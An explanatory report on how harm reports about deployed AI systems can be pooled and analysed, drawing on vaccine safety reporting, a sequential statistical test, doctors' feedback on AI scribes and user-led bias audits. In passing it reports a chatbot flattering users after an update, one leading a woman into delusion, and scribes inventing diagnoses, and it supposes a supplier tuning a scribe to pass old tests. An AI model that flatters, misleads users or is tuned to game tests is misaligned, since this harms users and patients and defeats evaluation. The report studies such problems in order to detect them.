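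These estimates are rough because the researchers applied OpenAI's figures to every company's chatbots, and applied OpenAI's results on especially difficult conversations to all conversations about self-harm. They estimated a 59 percent probability that use was rising while harm per conversation fell. Yet the raw harm count in one database of news reports rose from 2 to at least 10,014, almost entirely because of two entries that each summarised many cases.

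### How vaccine reporting works

The United States collects reports of health problems after vaccination through the Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System (VAERS). Anyone can report, and doctors and manufacturers must report certain events. Most reported events turn out not to be associated with vaccination, according to *About the Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System (VAERS)* from the CDC, the public health agency that helps run VAERS.

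The number of reports of vaccine side effects can change even when the vaccines do not. People report more when side effects are in the news. In May 2025 the public files began to include follow-up reports about events already on record, so the total rose without any new events. In October 2026 the US health department announced that it would reimburse doctors who report suspected side effects (Alvarado, 2026, *HHS launches new plan to strengthen vaccine injury research, reporting*). If the plan works, the number of reports will probably rise again.

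People are also more likely to report serious events than minor ones, according to the official guide to VAERS data. Few people report a sore arm, but by one estimate VAERS received reports of 68 percent of the paralytic polio cases caused by the oral polio vaccine. Even reports of serious events usually can't show risk, because they don't include the total number of doses given. *Postvaccine Hepatitis Reports More Often Serious in Children vs Adults* (McCormick, 2026) describes an analysis with this problem. The analysis found that hepatitis reports were more often serious in children, but it did not show whether any vaccine made hepatitis more likely.

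VAERS is useful because scientists investigate further when they see an unusual pattern. They can use the Vaccine Safety Datalink, which draws on medical records and so includes people who never filed a report. The US National Academies distinguish between detecting such a signal and evaluating it. AI developers could similarly use their records of conversations to evaluate signals, but outsiders usually can't see those records.

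### Aggregated individual reporting

*Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (Dai, Raji and colleagues, 2026) proposes a comparable system for AI. An organisation chooses one AI system, collects reports from the people that system affects, analyses the reports together as they arrive, and acts if they reveal a problem.

People who are affected by a system but don't use it can also report harm. For a bank's loan algorithm, these would be the applicants. For ChatGPT, they could include a man whose wife has come to believe, after two weeks of conversations with it, that she is a "chosen one".

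The details users need to report depend on the harm. An organisation looking for discrimination in lending might need only each applicant's demographic details and the claim of unfair treatment. An organisation looking for harm from a chatbot would want the conversation and an explanation of what went wrong. Organisations could also ask users how serious the problem was and what should have happened instead.

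Many complaint systems never analyse the reports together. The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau passes each complaint to the bank concerned, which has to respond. This may help the person who complained. Academics have also found patterns in the complaints, but Dai and colleagues know of no enforcement or legislation that resulted from the complaints as a whole. FairFare, by contrast, pooled data on ride-hailing drivers' pay, which helped drivers organise and influenced legislation.

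Social media can pool complaints informally, as it did when ChatGPT began flattering people in April 2025. But people mostly share failures that are funny or shocking, and reports of a fault that affects only a few users may never spread.

The possible responses depend on who runs the system. A developer can withdraw an update, a hospital can change its rules for using a product or press the supplier to fix it, and a charity can publish its findings or help people go to court.

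### A test that can run as reports arrive

Dai, Gradu and colleagues (2025), in *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence*, developed a statistical test for finding groups that send more reports than their size would suggest. It works as follows:

1. Find each group's share of the people who could report. In the earlier example, this is 10 percent.
2. Choose how far above that share would be worrying. A factor of 1.5 sets the limit at 15 percent of reports.
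3. Give each group a score of 1. Raise it whenever a report comes from the group, and lower it whenever one comes from somebody else.
4. Raise an alarm if a group's score reaches a fixed threshold.

The score works like a gambler's money. Suppose it is multiplied by 1.68 for each report from the group and by 0.88 for any other report. If the group sends exactly 15 percent of reports, the bet is fair, because the score stays the same on average:

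0.15 × 1.68 + 0.85 × 0.88 = 1

A gambler who starts with £1 and makes only fair bets has at most a one-in-ten chance of reaching £10, however long the game lasts. A threshold of 10 therefore keeps the chance of a false alarm to at most 10 percent, even if the developer checks after every report. But with an ordinary test, a developer who repeats it every week until the result is positive has a new chance each week of being misled by luck.

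Testing more groups creates more chances for a false alarm, so the threshold rises in proportion, from 10 for one group to 290 for 29. With these bets, a group whose true share of reports is 25 percent would typically reach 10 after about 70 reports and 290 after about 170. The researchers' version also adjusts the size of the bets as reports come in.

An alarm shows that a group is over-represented among the reports, not that the system harms it more. The test compares the group with all users, including its own members, so the ratio in the example is 25 ÷ 10 = 2.5 instead of 3. To draw a conclusion about harm, the developer has to assume a limit on how much more readily the group reports:

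risk compared with the average ≥ factor in the test ÷ reporting compared with the average

For example, suppose a group's share of reports is more than 1.75 times its share of users. If its members are at most 1.25 times as likely as the average user to report harm when it occurs, their risk of harm is at least 1.4 times the average.

The researchers tried the test on real VAERS reports of myocarditis (inflammation of the heart muscle) after COVID-19 vaccination in 2021. With a factor of 2, the betting test flagged men aged 18 to 29 after 61 reports, on 23 March. It flagged boys aged 12 to 17 after 241 reports, on 8 May, two days before US regulators authorised a vaccine for those aged 12 to 15. Later studies confirmed that young men were at greatest risk.

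This was easier than finding an unknown problem, because the researchers already knew which side effect to look for. They had to estimate each group's size from separate figures for age and sex. Young men also get myocarditis more often than most people even without a vaccine, so their share of the reports is not enough to show that the vaccine was responsible.

Their other test used 2019 records from three large US mortgage lenders. They simulated reports from rejected applicants and looked for groups that lenders often refused even though their debt levels were healthy. When applicants with healthier finances were more likely to report, the first alarm came after an average of 638 reports with a factor of 1.2. People in the flagged group were 1.7 times as likely as the average applicant to be refused despite having healthy finances. With a factor of 1.8, the first alarm took more than 16,000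 reports.

Misleading reports could make the results much worse. The researchers also tried a faster, approximate test in a simulation where people with the worst finances reported most. With a factor of 1.6, the first groups it flagged had, on average, only 1.05 times the average risk.

### What doctors reported about AI scribes

A real reporting system may receive very few reports. AI scribes listen to medical appointments and write the doctor's notes. In *Patient Safety Risks from AI Scribes*, Dai, Huang and colleagues (2025) studied comments that doctors in a large US hospital system sent through a scribe called Abridge between June 2024 and October 2025.

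| What the researchers counted | Number |
| --- | --- |
| Appointments | 50,123 |
| Doctors | 470 |
| Doctors who sent comments | 55 |
| Comments | 467 (0.93% of appointments) |
| Comments from the most active doctor | 151 |
| Comments left after removing subjects unrelated to safety | 390 |
| Comments about medication errors | 72 |

Software sorted the comments by subject, and the researchers checked the results. Of the safety-related comments, 18.5 percent concerned medication errors, including misspelled drug names, wrong doses and unclear instructions for gradually reducing a dose. Doctors also reported that the scribe had invented medical conditions or confused what a patient said with what a relative said.

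We can't conclude from these comments that the scribe made medication errors in 0.14 percent of appointments (72 of 50,123), because the other 415 doctors sent no comments and some may have corrected errors without reporting them. The mix of subjects is also unreliable. Sleep medicine accounted for 67 comments, apparently because one sleep specialist sent so many. Dai and colleagues describe the results as signals that safety problems exist, not as a measure of how common they are.

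They also analysed 428 survey responses from 279 doctors, most of whom used other companies' scribes. Some doctors praised the notes' accuracy, while others described invented diagnoses and incorrect vaccination records. Similar complaints from a larger group make it less likely that the problems were limited to the 55 doctors who commented.

To estimate an error rate, someone has to check notes that nobody complained about. In *Ambient AI Scribe Implementation in an Ambulatory Setting*, clinicians checked random notes and found that invented or missing details were infrequent. But the notes were their own, so they may have missed the same errors twice. The editorial *AI Scribes* mentions a validated tool for assessing the accuracy and safety of scribes' output, which independent reviewers could use to follow up doctors' reports.

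### Searching for bias together

Most users report faults they run into by chance. In a user-led audit, people search for faults on purpose and share what they find.

In *WeAudit*, Deng, Wang and colleagues (2025) had 45 students at a US university test Stable Diffusion, a model that makes images from text. Their website let students compare the results of two requests side by side. One student from Pakistan saw nothing wrong with the images of "Pakistani people" until comparing them with images of "Indian people", which were of much better quality. Of the 164 reports students submitted, 74 percent involved comparisons. Audits that let users compare results can therefore find unfair differences that a user would not notice from a single result.

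The students still overlooked a lot. Race and gender accounted for 69 percent of the labels they used for affected groups. Worked examples helped them get started, but those who read many examples often submitted close variations on them.

The researchers then recruited 84 people to check the reports. On average, about 80 percent of checkers could understand why the reporter found an image harmful. But in a few cases, all the researchers understood the harm and most checkers did not. Deng and colleagues suspect that these reports came from members of marginalised groups that were under-represented among the checkers. A developer that ignored every report that most checkers rejected would miss these harms.

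People may also accept a stereotype because they believe it. In *A Crowd-Audited Atlas of Implicit Bias in LLM-Powered Agents*, Alexander, Li and colleagues (2026) had AI agents play people of different races, genders or political views and choose what to do in everyday situations. They found 506 cases in which the choices differed between groups. They then showed 500 Americans pairs drawn from 306 of them and asked which case in each pair more deserved a review for bias.

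In one case, agents playing women were more likely than those playing men to set off an outdoor siren when a stranger came to the door. One participant objected that this made women seem fearful, but another found it realistic. Different participants who saw the same pair agreed 52.9 percent of the time, barely more than chance. Cases about gender ranked lowest in priority overall, even though some showed every non-binary character behaving identically. Alexander and colleagues conclude that these rankings should guide further investigation, not decide what is harmful.

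### False reports, privacy and missing figures

A small number of false reports can distort a comparison between groups. Suppose a group that makes up 10 percent of users sends 10 of 100 reports, all of them honest. If 20 people pretend to belong to the group and each send one false report, the group's share rises to 30 of 120, or 25 percent. The betting test can't prevent this because it only protects against differences that arise by chance. In its basic form, it also assumes that reports arrive independently, which may not be true after a post goes viral.

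Developers can limit each account to one report per fault, ask for the conversation and try to reproduce the problem. They shouldn't dismiss reports just because people coordinated them, since users may organise to report a real fault.

These checks can conflict with privacy. A conversation may contain a diagnosis or details about someone else, and comparing groups may require knowing users' ages, ethnicities or disabilities. An independent organisation could hold this information and give the developer only totals. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) describes a precedent in aviation, where NASA collects confidential safety reports for the regulator.

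Outsiders often don't know how many people use a system or who they are. If the group in the first example made up 20 percent of users instead of 10, it would have filed 1.3 times as many reports per person as everyone else, not 3 times as many. Mengesha and colleagues found that usage data for most types of AI harm either don't exist or aren't public. Monthly user numbers would help outsiders track trends, but comparing groups would require numbers for each group.

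Developers have better information than outside organisations, but also an interest in playing down bad results. In their proposal for aggregated reporting, Dai and colleagues warn that a company could define the investigation too narrowly or keep its findings secret. Outside organisations have less control over how the company responds. In 2020 and 2021, Mozilla pooled reports of YouTube videos that people regretted watching and found that YouTube's recommendations were disproportionately responsible. YouTube responded publicly but never said whether it had changed its algorithm as a result.

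Independent projects can also run out of money. EU law requires some developers to monitor their systems after release, but Mengesha and colleagues point out that it doesn't say how to analyse the data. An independent body with stable funding could collect reports and publish the results, and the law could require developers to provide usage figures and respond to the findings.

### Combining the evidence before a release

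A developer or customer can combine users' reports with expert reviews, targeted tests and incident records. But if they average all of these into one score, approval can hide a warning.

Suppose a hospital tries an updated AI scribe in 2,000 appointments, and five doctors report that it makes mistakes in instructions for tapering drugs. The hospital then compares the old and new versions.

| Evidence | Old version | New version |
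| --- | --- | --- |
| Doctors satisfied with the notes | 80% | 92% |
| Correct doses in 400 random notes, checked by pharmacists | 99% | 98% |
| Correct instructions in 500 test conversations about tapering | 98% | 94% |
| Appointments without a recorded injury, out of 2,000 | 100% | 100% |
| Average | 94% | 96% |

The new version has the better average but gets tapering instructions wrong three times as often. A difference that large would rarely occur by chance in 500 conversations. The doctors' satisfaction raises the average but doesn't show that the warning is mistaken, because a doctor who likes a note may not have noticed the wrong dose.

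The other results don't answer the question either. The pharmacists found eight errors in the new notes and four in the old ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Finding no injuries in 2,000 appointments would still be consistent with a true injury rate of about 1 in 670, and some injuries might not appear for weeks.

The hospital could instead require evidence about the specific harm before dismissing a warning:

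1. Before the trial, it decides which harms would stop the release and how many errors it would accept.
2. A user's report, an expert's objection or an incident elsewhere can start an investigation. One credible report is enough for a severe harm, while minor faults need a pattern.
3. Staff try to reproduce the fault and design a test for it. Experts also check a random sample of outputs, including some that nobody complained about.
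4. The release goes ahead only if the new version passes that test. User satisfaction can then help the hospital choose between versions that pass.
5. After release, the hospital keeps testing and tracks reports per appointment. It decides in advance what result would make it return to the old version.

Under these rules, the hospital would wait for the supplier to fix the tapering instructions, then test them with new conversations in case the supplier had tuned the scribe to the old ones. OpenAI followed the same principle after the sycophantic GPT-4o update, when it promised to let testers' concerns block a release even when users like the model.

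A report can start an investigation but can't stop a release by itself, so a false one should cause only a short delay. The choice can be harder when the fault is real. If the new scribe were worse at tapering instructions but missed fewer allergies, keeping the old version would also put patients at risk. The hospital would have to compare how often each error occurred and how much harm it could do. It might use the new version for most appointments and keep the old one for patients who are tapering a drug.
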